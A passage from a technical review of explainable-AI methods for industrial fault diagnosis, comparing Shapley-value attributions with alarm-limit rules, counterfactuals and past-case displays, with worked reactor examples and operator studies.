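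Fault maps link score patterns to types of fault. A faulty temperature sensor might receive nearly all of the attribution for an alarm, while fouling might divide it between the valve position and the coolant temperature. Once an engineer has named the groups of similar patterns, a new alarm that resembles one of them suggests a diagnosis. Naming the groups requires examples of known faults, either past or simulated. For an unfamiliar fault, the operator would still have the contribution map.

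The team tested the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and the Tennessee Eastman process, with faults that included catalyst decay, fouling, feed disturbances and sticking valves. In an earlier conference paper, *Break the Trade-Off Relationship between Detection and Diagnosis Performance*, Jang, Moon and colleagues (2022) compared it with an established method that tries correcting one reading at a time and measures how far the alarm index falls. They found that the SHAP map isolated the faulty variables well and reduced smearing, in which a faulty sensor's effect spreads to the scores of healthy ones.

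The journal paper reports "exact fault diagnosis" for single and multiple faults, and score patterns that differ by fault type. A diagnosis counted as successful if it recovered the faults that the researchers had put into the simulation. This is a stronger test than judging whether a chart looks plausible, but "exact" has a limited meaning for faults such as fault 4, whose cause none of the Tennessee Eastman variables measures.

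### Two systems from 2026

In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process*, Avanashilingam and Velayudhan (2026) of the automation company Yokogawa split each signal into a slow trend and faster cycles. They train one classifier on the trends and another on the cycles, then average the classifiers' fault probabilities. SHAP scores for each classifier show whether the evidence for a fault came from a gradual drift or an oscillation. The difference could matter to an operator because fouling tends to cause drift, while a sticking valve tends to cause oscillation.

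Accuracy rose from 93.19% with a single classifier to 94.56%. The paper's larger figure, an average gain of 4.34%, covers only the seven classes that improved. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan point to the different variables that SHAP ranked highest in each branch as evidence of a good explanation, and they leave the detailed interpretation to process engineers. The cycle classifier relied most on the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and the trend classifier on the flow of feed A.

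In one example, Avanashilingam and Velayudhan report a strong link between the trend in feed A's flow and fault 5, in which the condenser's cooling water becomes warmer. They say that such links make it easier to find root causes. However, feed A enters the plant before the reactor, and the condenser comes after it. The flow may help the classifier tell fault 5 from other faults, but an operator who took the attribution score to show the fault's location would go to the wrong equipment.

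Yar, Lail and Shah (2026), in *ASTRO*, describe a neural network that detects cyberattacks on a water-treatment test rig with 51 sensors and actuators. They checked its SHAP scores against an attack whose targets they knew. The attacked level sensors and the pumps connected to them had the highest scores, while distant parts of the rig had little influence. The team took this as confirmation that the network had located the attack. This result from physical equipment is encouraging, but it comes from a chart of one attack.

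The detector also raised about 20,000 false alarms in 496,800 seconds of normal running, an average of one every 25 seconds. Many of them may have come in unbroken runs that an alarm system could merge. If they did not, they would amount to an alarm flood, and a short list of sensors for each one would not make the workload manageable.

All these teams present their explanations as useful to operators, but their evidence comes from simulations and a test rig. Bhakte and colleagues say an operator can use the scores in real time to choose a strategy. University of the Philippines Diliman's *Breakthrough research shows the potential of Explainable AI for industrial fault diagnosis* (2023), from the department of one of Jang's co-authors, says the fault-map method can help operators diagnose problems quickly and act on them. Yar and colleagues expect explanations to help operators respond to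 an attack without a costly false shutdown. Measuring these benefits would require operators to diagnose the same faults with and without the scores. Avanashilingam and Velayudhan list explanations tailored to shift operators as future work.

### How widely engineers use SHAP

*Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*, a review by Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026), found that SHAP and feature-importance methods are the most widely used in the field. Feature importance usually means a sensor's overall effect on a model's accuracy, so it does not explain individual alarms. LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, is less common, partly because of concerns about how well it works on large systems. An earlier review by three of the same researchers lists SHAP studies on chemical plants, 3D printers, bearings, electric motors and jet engines. This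 range supports the claim that SHAP works with many kinds of model, but its popularity is little evidence that the scores help anyone find a fault.

The 2026 review identifies heavy computation and limited real-time performance as obstacles. The water-plant network takes 12.4 milliseconds per run, so an estimate that needs 3,000 sequential runs would take about 37 seconds. An operator could usually wait that long, but the rig records a new reading every second, so the software could not explain every reading.

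Judging whether an explanation is good is harder, and the review lists it as an open question. Maged and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that researchers often rely on subjective judgement. *CS-SHAP* (2025), which adapts SHAP to the vibration frequencies of machines, acknowledges that there is often no objective standard for comparison. An engineer who already knows the fault can easily find a chart convincing, but an operator has to use the chart without knowing the fault.

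### Finding out that a model relies on the wrong sensor

Model developers have a different use for the scores, which is to check whether a detector is giving the right answer for the wrong reason. Such a detector can fail when conditions change. The evidence for this use is more direct. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* that the problem was widespread in the anomaly detectors of the time. Standard validation does not reveal it, because the test data often contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. In their study, the cause was often the detector's structure, which prevented it from picking up the relevant features however much data it had.

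Such a mistake is easy to make with the Tennessee Eastman data. In the version that Avanashilingam and Velayudhan used, faults begin one hour into each faulty training run and eight hours into each faulty test run, and every record includes its position in the run. If a developer left that position among the inputs, a detector could learn to treat almost everything after the first hour as a fault. It would do well on other training runs but raise false alarms for seven hours in each faulty test run. A SHAP chart would probably show the position near the top, and the developer could then remove it and retrain the detector.

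Attribution scores describe the model instead of the plant, which is not a problem for a developer checking the model. A high score for an irrelevant input is a useful discovery. The developer still needs knowledge of the plant to decide that an input is irrelevant, but can ask a process engineer without the pressure of a live fault.

Developers also use attribution scores to remove inputs a model does not need. In *Explainability*, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021) did this with relevance scores, which trace a neural network's output back through its layers and are not Shapley values. Removing the irrelevant variables made detection and diagnosis more accurate. *An explainable hybrid deep learning-enabled intelligent fault detection and diagnosis approach* (2026) notes that several other fault-diagnosis studies have used explanations to simplify their models.

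Removing inputs to simplify a model can make its attribution scores less useful to an operator. If the cooling-valve position and the coolant flow nearly always change together, a classifier may need only one of them, and a developer might reasonably drop the flow. If a pipe later becomes blocked, the flow reading would reveal it, but the attribution chart can rank only the inputs that the developer kept.

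## The case that Shapley values measure the wrong thing

Several critics argue that Shapley values can mislead a reader even when computed exactly. They object to how the scores are defined, so faster or more accurate estimates would not resolve their objections. How much each objection matters in a plant depends on what the reader wants to learn from the chart: which readings the alarm depended on, how the alarm would respond to a change, where the cause lies, or why a measurement differs from its prediction.

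### Scores for readings that made no difference

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of inputs is *sufficient* if fixing them at their present values guarantees the present output, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any input from it would lose that guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

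One of their example functions could serve as an alarm for two cooling pumps, A and B, only one of which runs at a time. The alarm has three yes-or-no inputs: whether A is the running pump (*R*), whether A is vibrating (*V*ᴬ) and whether B is vibrating (*V*ᴮ). It sounds when the running pump vibrates:

$$\text{alarm}=(R\text{ and }V^A)\ \text{ or }\ (\text{not }R\text{ and }V^B)$$

Suppose A is running and vibrating while B stands still. The first two readings together guarantee the alarm, and neither does so alone. They form the only minimal sufficient set, so B's vibration reading is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva's value function treats all eight combinations of inputs as equally likely and averages the output over the unknown ones:

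| Known readings | Average output | Alarm guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | No |
| Running pump | 0.50 | No |
| A's vibration | 0.75 | No |
| B's vibration | 0.25 | No |
| Running pump, A's vibration | 1.00 | Yes |
| Running pump, B's vibration | 0.50 | No |
| A's vibration, B's vibration | 0.50 | No |
| All three | 1.00 | Yes |

The Shapley values are 0.25 for the running pump, 0.375 for A's vibration and −0.125 for B's. B's reading gets a score although it could not have changed the alarm. The score comes from the orders in which B's reading becomes known before the identity of the running pump, when a quiet pump B makes an alarm less likely.

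The opposite error, a Shapley value of 0 for an input that determines the output, is also possible. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first input is 1. Otherwise, it is −½ if the second input is 0 and 1½ if the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is ¼. Learning the first input before the second raises the expected output by ¼, while learning it after the second lowers the expected output by ¼, so the two contributions cancel.

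Huang and Marques-Silva's *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such failures occur for some yes-or-no functions with any given number of inputs above two or three. Létoffé and colleagues give further examples with continuous inputs and outputs. These results show that the scores can fail this way, but not how often they do in trained fault detectors.

The critics have also proposed a repair in *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025), which keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. A set of known inputs has value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. In the pump example, the credit in each order goes to whichever of the two relevant readings comes later, so those two get 0.5 each and B's vibration gets 0. For a continuous output such as a fault probability, the developer also has to decide how small a change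 counts as no change.

Checking for a guarantee is slow in a complex model, so nuSHAP, the software for the corrected scores, checks only a sample of cases. With continuous sensors, this can mean that no two cases match exactly and every sensor gets the same score, the failure that Sundararajan and Najmi found in the conditional version. The 2025 method can accept near matches, but the developer again has to decide how close they must be.

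Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven standard datasets, none from a process plant. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives the highest ranks the most weight. The average was 0.84 for a dataset with four inputs and 0.0 for images of handwritten digits, so their summary, "essentially no correlation", is too strong. On the three datasets with 42 to 57 inputs, which is close to the number of variables in the Tennessee Eastman process, the averages were between 0.19 and 0.42. The two methods would often give an operator different lists, but the comparison does not show which list would lead to the fault sooner.

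A defender of ordinary Shapley values can reply that this definition of relevance is too strict. B's quiet reading is evidence to someone who does not know which pump is running, and averaging over all orders is meant to count such evidence. A guarantee must also hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations the plant never produces. In a neural network with 52 inputs, some odd combination could probably cancel almost any alarm, so nearly every sensor would count as relevant.

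A better baseline also corrects the scores in the pump example. If the baseline is normal operation with pump A on, A's vibration gets the whole score and the other two readings get zero. Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that value functions built on a baseline are also inadequate, because they fail in other examples.

Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge a controversy over whether their minimal sets match *abduction*, or reasoning from an observation to its explanation. They also quote researchers who defend SHAP because it has contributed to discoveries, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That reply is fair, but a record of correctly located faults would be better evidence than popularity.

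A small Shapley score for a sensor is weak evidence that a fault alarm depended on it, and a score of zero does not rule the sensor out. The corrected scores deal with both problems in small logical models, but they still describe the detector rather than the plant.

### Predicting how the alarm would respond to a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using Shapley values to infer how changing an input would change a model's output can be no better than guessing. An operator who sees a large positive score for coolant temperature therefore cannot safely conclude that a lower temperature would make the alarm less likely.

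A Shapley value does not show how the fault score would respond to a small change in an input. Suppose a detector's only input is coolant temperature, and its fault score is 0.1 at the baseline of 20 °C and 0.8 at the present 30 °C. The Shapley value is the difference, 0.7. It is the same whether the score rises steadily with temperature or peaks at 28 °C and then falls, even though a slightly lower temperature would reduce the score in the first case and raise it in the second.

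The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the full change in output (the efficiency axiom). It is *linear* if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who has to choose between two accounts of the model, for example that its output rises or that it falls as one reading increases slightly. The user may apply any decision rule to the scores. The rule's *specificity* is its worst-case chance of accepting the first account when that account is true, and its *sensitivity* is its worst-case chance of choosing the second when that is true. The theorem states:

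$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. The proof needs two assumptions:

- **The reading and the baseline:** the sensor's range extends beyond the changes in question on both sides, and the baseline includes some readings outside the span of those changes. A single training record there is enough.
- **The model:** it belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in either way near the present reading and to follow a different course, made of straight pieces, elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

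The proof works by changing the model's output far from the alarm, which can give a sensor any chosen score without changing the model's behaviour near the alarm. The sensor can therefore have the same score in two models that respond to it in opposite ways near the alarm.

The theorem concerns the worst case within a family of models, so some charts may still be useful. It excludes linear models, for which the scores reveal the response. For very small changes, the model's gradient gives the right answer. Decision trees fall outside the theorem as stated because their output changes in jumps, although a similar construction would probably work for them.

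Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a simple family of one-input curves, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and larger ones on three image datasets, and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output more, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These 2022 tests did not include plant data.

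They advise defining the question and then testing it directly by running the model with changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a developer wants to know whether moving one reading by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If it can, five runs at random points within that 5% will detect this at least 92% of the time, by their formula. The test never gives a false positive. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several readings may change together. For ten readings, over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs, or 20 seconds with a detector that needs a millisecond per run.

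Most of this criticism does not refute the defenders' main claim, because a score can still lead an operator to the right equipment even if it doesn't show how the detector would respond to a different reading. The theorem does weaken the case for using a chart to decide what to do, which is the last question in the test of a usable explanation. Rerunning the detector with changed readings is a better way to find out which ones would silence the alarm. Like the marginal scores, though, this method changes only the numbers entering the model, so it cannot predict the effect of adjusting the real plant.

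### Duplicate sensors and the need for causal knowledge

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that both common ways of filling in unknown readings cause problems. The conditional version has difficulty with sensors that carry the same information, which are common in plants because engineers fit duplicate transmitters to important measurements.

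The effect is easy to calculate for the cooled reactor. Take the detector from the worked example, without its concentration sensor. Its fault probability is 0.05 with no known readings, 0.25 with the coolant flow, 0.15 with the reactor temperature and 0.65 with both. The Shapley values are 0.35 for flow and 0.25 for temperature. Now add a second flow transmitter that always agrees with the first. Under the conditional version, knowing either transmitter is as good as knowing both, and the scores become:

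| Sensor | One flow transmitter | Two flow transmitters |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, first transmitter | **0.35** | 0.15 |
| Flow, second transmitter | – | 0.15 |
| Reactor temperature | 0.25 | **0.30** |

Temperature now ranks first, although the plant and the fault probability are the same. The two flow scores do not add up to the original 0.35 either.

The marginal version has a different weakness. It runs the model on the impossible plant states described earlier. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an input that is the product of two others. In a plant, this could be the heat removed by the coolant, which software calculates from the flow and the temperature rise. The marginal version may combine today's flow and temperatures with a heat figure from another day. They also cite a demonstration that a developer can make a biased model look fair in KernelSHAP explanations by making it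 behave fairly on such inconsistent inputs.

One proposed fix counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. A duplicate or downstream reading then gets no credit for information its cause has already supplied. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for this causal knowledge a serious limitation, because the scores depend on what the developer knows or assumes. The limitation is less severe in a plant than in lending or hiring, since engineers have piping diagrams and know which way materials flow. Control loops are harder to put in order, because the valve position and the temperature affect each other.

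Kumar and colleagues also object, drawing on Miller's review, that the scores do not fit the way people explain things. A Shapley value contrasts the present output with an average, but that average may not correspond to any real state of the plant. A plant that alternates between two production rates, for example, may never run at the average rate. Using normal operation at the present rate as the baseline largely answers this objection.

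Kumar and colleagues also object that people select a few causes, whereas Shapley values spread the credit over all of them. Their example, from Miller's review, is a beetle species in which either of two mutations lengthens the wings, but only at certain temperatures. People prefer to cite the temperature, because long wings always require it. Shapley values fit this preference better than Kumar and colleagues suggest. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with a baseline that has neither mutation and the wrong temperature, the values are ⅔ for temperature and ⅙ for each mutation. If the beetle has only one mutation, however, that mutation and temperature get ½ each.

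Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already defended the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish a real property, such as the flow in a pipe, from the number that enters the model. Changing that number changes the output, so the inputs cause the output in a narrow, technical sense. To measure one input's effect, a developer should fix its value, take the other inputs from stored records, and average the model's outputs. This requires no knowledge of causes in the plant.

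Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that has two inputs, one an exact copy of the other, and ignores the copy. As with the two correlated temperatures earlier, the conditional version gives the unused copy a share of the credit, and the marginal version gives it none. They consider only the marginal answer correct, because the model never uses the copy.

They also ran experiments on linear models, and the marginal scores came closer to the correct ones. But they defined a correct score as an input's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the marginal version computes for a linear model. The experiments therefore illustrate the argument but don't test it independently.

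The defence strengthens the case for giving developers marginal scores, but it does not solve the problem of impossible states. Janzing and colleagues also state that it does not concern causal relations outside the computer, which are the ones an operator needs to know about. For an alarm chart, the simplest precaution is to treat duplicate transmitters as one player before computing the scores, so that adding a spare transmitter cannot push the cooling system down the list.

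### Explaining a prediction instead of the departure from it

Some monitoring systems predict one measurement from others and raise an alarm when the real measurement is too far from the prediction. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) shows that Shapley values do not explain this kind of alarm. Its main example is a building's energy use, which a model predicts from measurements such as outdoor temperature and humidity.

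Suppose a model predicts the temperature of the coolant leaving a reactor from the feed rate and the temperature of the coolant entering it. The average prediction is 36 °C. Today the model predicts 40 °C, with Shapley values of +3 for the feed rate and +1 for the incoming coolant. If the outlet sensor also reads 40 °C, there is no alarm. If it reads 55 °C, something is badly wrong, but the Shapley values are still +3 and +1.

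Explaining the difference between prediction and measurement does not help. Let *f* stand for the prediction from a set of known inputs *S*, averaged over the unknown ones, and let *y* be the measurement. When input *i* joins the set, its contribution is:

$$[f_{S\cup\{i\}}-y]-[f_S-y]=f_{S\cup\{i\}}-f_S$$

The measured outlet temperature cancels out of the Shapley calculation. If the developer counts it as another player, the chart gains a bar for it, but the other two bars stay the same. Idé and Abe prove that integrated gradients and LIME have the same limitation.

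As an alternative, Idé and Abe look for the correction to the inputs that would make the real measurement most likely under the model. In the example, the correction might be to treat the incoming coolant as 15 degrees warmer than its sensor reads, which would explain the outlet temperature. This gives the operator something to check, but it could mislead if the outlet sensor is faulty, because the method corrects only the inputs. They report favourable feedback from experts who used it on a real building.

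The cancellation depends on using the plain difference. Many detectors use the squared error instead, and the measurement then remains in the result. By the additivity axiom, the score of input *i* for the squared error is:

$$\phi_i\bigl[(f-y)^2\bigr]=\phi_i\bigl[f^2\bigr]-2y\,\phi_i[f]$$

When the outlet reading rises from 40 to 55 °C, the feed rate's score therefore falls by 2 × 15 × 3 = 90. This makes sense because a high feed rate raises the prediction, bringing it closer to the high measurement.

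The objection thus applies to systems that predict a measurement and then explain the prediction or its plain difference from the measurement. It does not apply to a fault classifier, because the fault probability is the output that needs explaining. It also does not apply to the method of Jang and colleagues, which uses SHAP to divide up the plant-health index that signals the fault.

Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, also explain the anomaly score. They fill in unknown readings with the values that make the score as low as possible. If a cooling valve is wide open, for example, an unknown flow reading is given the value that looks most normal for that valve position. This should avoid many impossible combinations of readings. Tests on several datasets and detectors suggested that the resulting Shapley values help locate anomalies. Takeishi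 and Kawahara nevertheless regard this as a relaxed version of the problem, because locating an anomaly rigorously requires a causal model of the system.

The bars in a Shapley chart add up to the quantity the chart explains. In the outlet-temperature example, they add up to 4 degrees, the difference between today's prediction and the average prediction. The alarm is about the 15-degree difference between the prediction and the measurement, and the bars explain none of it.

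## The case for explaining with alarm limits, past cases and counterfactuals

Operators already describe trouble by saying that a reading has crossed its limit, that the plant looks as it did before the last shutdown, or that the reactor would be fine if the cooling water were colder. Some researchers would present a model's output in these forms instead of as a chart of scores. Bhakte and Srinivasan came to this view after building the integrated-gradients method for fault classifiers. They wrote in 2024 that selecting the key variables helps, but that operators would gain more insight from distinct if–else scenarios.

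They have kept attribution scores and added to them. Their 2024 method still uses integrated gradients to choose which variables to show. Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, used KernelSHAP to explain the moves of an automatic controller on a simulated reactor.

### Limits in the manner of an alarm

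An ordinary alarm is a rule about one reading. In *OperAItor*, a high alarm starts when the reading reaches a limit and clears only after the reading falls a set margin below it, so that the alarm does not switch on and off repeatedly. With a limit of 125 °C and a margin of 1 °C, the alarm starts at 125 °C and clears below 124 °C. The limit leaves some room before an interlock acts.

In 2023, Bhakte, Chakane and Srinivasan published Limit-based Explanations for Monitoring (LEMON), which describes a neural network's output in similar terms. Garg and Srinivasan (2024) write in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC* that LEMON builds a local model around the present readings and uses alarm limits to explain the result. It does not depend on the detector's internal structure. Pathak and colleagues say it outputs the important variables, each with the range that causes the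 fault. In *FaultExplainer*, Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) list the 2023 work among methods that use Shapley values, which fits neither description.

A developer can fit a local model of this general kind, as in this invented example. A classifier reports fouling in the cooled reactor while the cooling valve is 82% open.

1. Make 1,000 copies of the present readings, each slightly altered.
2. Run the classifier on every copy. Suppose it labels 400 of them "fouling" and 600 "normal".
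3. Find the limit on one reading that best separates the two groups. "Valve more than 74% open" covers 380 of the fouling copies and 40 of the normal ones, so it agrees with the classifier on 940 copies.
4. Add another condition if it improves the agreement. "Feed below 105% of its usual rate" reduces the coverage to 372 fouling copies and 8 normal ones, and raises the agreement to 964.

The operator would read, "Fouling, because the valve is more than 74% open while the feed is below 105% of its usual rate." Anyone in the control room can check both conditions in seconds. The rule also shows whether a reading is too high or too low, which a Shapley value does not. Alarm limits therefore do better than Shapley scores on the first part of the four-question test, whether the operator can check the claim.

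Counterfactuals are less useful for judging urgency. An engineer sets an ordinary alarm limit to leave time for a response, whereas 74% is only the opening at which this classifier's answer changes. That opening may also be different when the feed rate is higher. An operator used to ordinary limits, which stay the same until an engineer changes them, could misjudge today's alarm by relying on the 74% from last week's.

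Separate limits are also poorly suited to faults in which the relationship between variables breaks down. If the valve is 70% open and the flow is low, both readings may be within their usual ranges, and only the combination is wrong. A rule made of limits needs many small ranges to describe such a fault. The altered copies can also include impossible plant states, as the marginal version of Shapley values does.

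The rule names a piece of equipment, but it doesn't show that the valve is responding to the fouling or include a remedy. *OperAItor* notes that even a configured alarm informs the operator without determining the corrective action, though the alarm's written record should at least suggest one.

### Past cases from a simulated reactor

The 2024 method of Bhakte and Srinivasan shows the operator stored samples that resemble the present one. After choosing the variables, the program searches the training data for the nearest samples of a given class:

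$$x^{*}_{c}=\arg\min_{x_j:\;y_j=c} d(x,x_j)$$

Here *x* is the present sample, *xⱼ* is a stored sample with label *yⱼ*, and *d* is the distance between them. When *c* is the class that the network predicted, the results are *prototypes*, typical examples of the predicted state. When *c* is one of the next most probable classes, Bhakte and Srinivasan call the results *counterfactuals*. The usual definition is stricter and requires the smallest change to the input that would change the output. A stored sample is rarely that close, but its advantage is that the plant, or at least its simulator, has actually produced that state.

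The simulated reactor has two normal steady states and five possible faults. In the test run described earlier, the coolant gradually gets colder. The operator's plots show ten prototypes and ten counterfactuals around the current sample, with outlet concentration on one axis and a temperature on the other.

At sample 25, before the fault, the network gives the normal state a probability of 0.97, and the sample is in the middle of the normal cluster. At sample 38, the network wrongly ranks catalyst deactivation above the coolant fault and still gives the normal state a probability of 0.24. The plots show this sample close to the boundaries between three clusters, so an operator can see that the diagnosis is doubtful.

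The stored cases also suggest a way to tell the two faults apart. According to Bhakte and Srinivasan, a reading that changes on its own confirms catalyst deactivation, while a concentration that moves by 0.0015 mol/L for each degree of temperature confirms the coolant fault. This is a good kind of explanation because it separates two causes by something measurable, but it would be hard to use in practice. The concentrations in the plot are around 0.04 mol/L, so the operator would have to detect a change of about 4% early in a fault, despite any analyser noise.

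By sample 85, the network assigns 0.78 to the coolant fault. An operator might wonder why the fault is not catalyst deactivation, since the concentration is within the range for that fault. The plots show that both temperatures have fallen too far for it. This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, which a chart of scores against an average baseline does not provide.

All of this needs a library of labelled faults. A nearest-case search also returns a result however poor the match, so it would show an unrecorded fault beside the wrong precedents. Manca and Fay (2024), in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods*, address this problem for alarm floods by treating classification as an open-set problem, meaning that the classifier must also recognise when a new flood belongs to none of the known types.

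### A changed reading and an available action

At sample 38, Bhakte and Srinivasan also derive advice from the nearest normal samples. The coolant temperature needs to rise to 345.20 °C and the reactor temperature to 402.10 °C to restore normal operation. They call this actionable guidance, but an operator cannot directly set either temperature.

The fault has disturbed the coolant temperature, so the advice to raise it amounts to "undo the fault". Someone would have to find out why the coolant is cold, perhaps at the cooling tower or a heat exchanger upstream. The reactor temperature depends on the feed, the reaction and the cooling. An operator can influence it through a valve or a controller's setpoint, but the advice does not specify which to use or how far to move it.

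The search for target values also uses only the present readings and the stored normal ones, so the targets are the same whichever fault is present. This is so even though catalyst deactivation and cold coolant need different repairs. Warming the reactor might even need caution, since it contains more unreacted material than usual, which would react faster at a higher temperature.

The operator might still work out a remedy. At the target temperatures, the reactor is 56.9 degrees hotter than the coolant. If the coolant is 2 degrees too cold, the difference is 58.9 degrees and the jacket removes about 3.5% more heat. Slightly reducing the coolant flow could compensate and return the reactor to 402.10 °C. But the coolant supply would still be too cold, so the classifier might keep reporting a fault after the operator had dealt with its effects.

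The opposite result is more dangerous. In fault 4 of the Tennessee Eastman process, the clearest abnormal reading is the high cooling-water flow that makes up for the warmer water, so the smallest change that makes the readings look normal is probably a lower flow. An operator following that suggestion would reduce the cooling that was keeping the reactor safe. Gravanis and colleagues list reactor temperature, coolant outlet temperature and the cooling-water valve as the variables most affected by reactor faults. Only the valve is a manipulated variable, and in fault 4 the operator should not return it to its usual position.

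Restricting the search to manipulated variables would therefore not be enough. If the program changes the valve position but not the temperatures, it creates a state the plant would never reach. The program needs a model of how the temperatures would respond to the valve, and a detector trained to recognise faults does not provide one.

Bhakte and Srinivasan's idea of a *nearest optimal* state comes closer to a real decision. If the plant cannot return to its first normal state, the operator could aim for the second, to which the network assigns a probability of 0.20 at sample 85. This resembles holding a unit in a degraded but stable state. But the coolant was on a downward ramp, so the reactor might not stay in a steady state that it briefly resembled. They report no simulation in which anyone followed the advice, and no operator took part. They leave systematic recovery strategies to future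 work.

### What validity, sparsity and distance measure

Researchers often judge counterfactuals with measures that do not require a person. Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, a group led from the truck maker Scania, used three of them:

- **Validity:** the share of counterfactuals that the detector classifies as normal.
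- **Sparsity:** the share of signals that the counterfactual changes, so a lower figure is better.
- **Distance:** the average size of the change over all signals and times, on a scale where 1 is a signal's full range in the normal training data.

Their detector is an autoencoder. The explanation method first selects the signals with large reconstruction errors through most of the time window. It then adjusts only those signals, in up to 75,000 small steps, to bring the anomaly score down. They compared this with a version that could adjust every signal, using data from a water-pump test rig with 8 signals and from a truck with 11:

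| Data | Signals adjusted | Validity | Sparsity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump rig | All | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.214 |
| Pump rig | Selected | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.150 |
| Truck | All | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.200 |
| Truck | Selected | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.156 |

The improvement in sparsity is large, but the method guarantees most of it by holding the other signals fixed. The distances are harder to interpret because the average includes the signals that did not change. Dividing 0.150 by 0.16 suggests that each adjusted signal on the pump rig moved by roughly 0.94 of its normal range, compared with 0.21 when all of them could move. The operator would see fewer changes, each more than four times as large. The comparison does not isolate the effect of selecting signals, because only the version that adjusted every signal had a penalty for distance.

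A more serious problem is that an operator would be as likely to receive a "valid" explanation when nothing was wrong with the pump as when there was a real fault. In the pump-rig results, the detector flagged 4,361 time windows, and 1,573 of these were false alarms. The counterfactuals were valid for 68% of the true alarms and 68% of the false ones.

The measures also do not distinguish useful counterfactuals from uninformative ones. In the truck data, a signal that normally follows a neighbouring one almost exactly had gone flat. The counterfactual restored most of that relationship, so someone who knows the truck could conclude that the sensor was broken. For an unbalanced rotor on the pump rig, the counterfactual was that the vibration should be lower. This is true, but cavitation (vapour bubbles collapsing in the pump), another of the rig's faults, also causes vibration, and a maintenance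 team would need to know which of the two it was.

*GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that sparsity is a poor guide to what people find clear. Its method produces counterfactuals that look like real examples of the other class. The method improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods and received the highest interpretability scores in a human study. The data were radar recordings of gestures and the pen strokes of handwritten letters, so the study supports the general point but doesn't show that plant operators would benefit.

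### Past cases in a pulp mill

Control-room operators already search for past cases. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (2025), Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When a key measurement drifted, the operators plotted the related variables over the past eight hours or less. If they couldn't find the reason there, they went back weeks, months or even a year to find a similar situation and see what had worked.

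The team built a display around this habit. A neural network forecast the pulp's kappa value, which measures the lignin left in the pulp and should be about 30. If the forecast fell outside the range from 27 to 32, the display showed the five most similar past situations in which the value had stayed within that range. The operator could plot any sensor's readings from the past and present situations on the same chart. A second panel showed how much weight the network gave each sensor, using its own importance scores rather than Shapley values.

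Five operators tried the prototype in 2024. When asked which explanation helped them find what adjustment to make, three chose the past cases and one chose both kinds. Four preferred both kinds for understanding the forecast. These are opinions about a prototype from one plant. The team discovered too late to correct them that some of its sensor names were wrong, so the operators had to treat it as a mock-up. The trial therefore could not show whether they would have chosen better adjustments.

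Still, unlike an artificial counterfactual, a past case can include a record of what people did and what happened next. If fouling last spring used up the valve's remaining travel in five hours, and cutting the feed by a tenth stopped it, the record helps operators judge how urgent the problem is and choose what to do. This requires a library of whole episodes, including the operators' actions, whereas Bhakte and Srinivasan plot single samples. The past case also has to be a good match, because warm water and fouling can produce the same readings, and a remedy copied from the wrong case may fail. The Swedish operators seem to have been aware of this. Some were dissatisfied when a past case did not match the present readings exactly, and they wanted more context to judge how similar the two situations were.

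### Counterfactuals for trends and forecasts

Most plant faults develop over time, which makes a plausible counterfactual harder to construct. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) explains that methods that treat a time series as a plain list of numbers often produce jumps that the real process could not make. The paper covers predictive maintenance, where the model estimates how the risk of failure changes over time. A counterfactual for such a model can describe a change in when failure becomes likely, so this approach could convey how urgent a fault is, which alarm limits and single samples do not.

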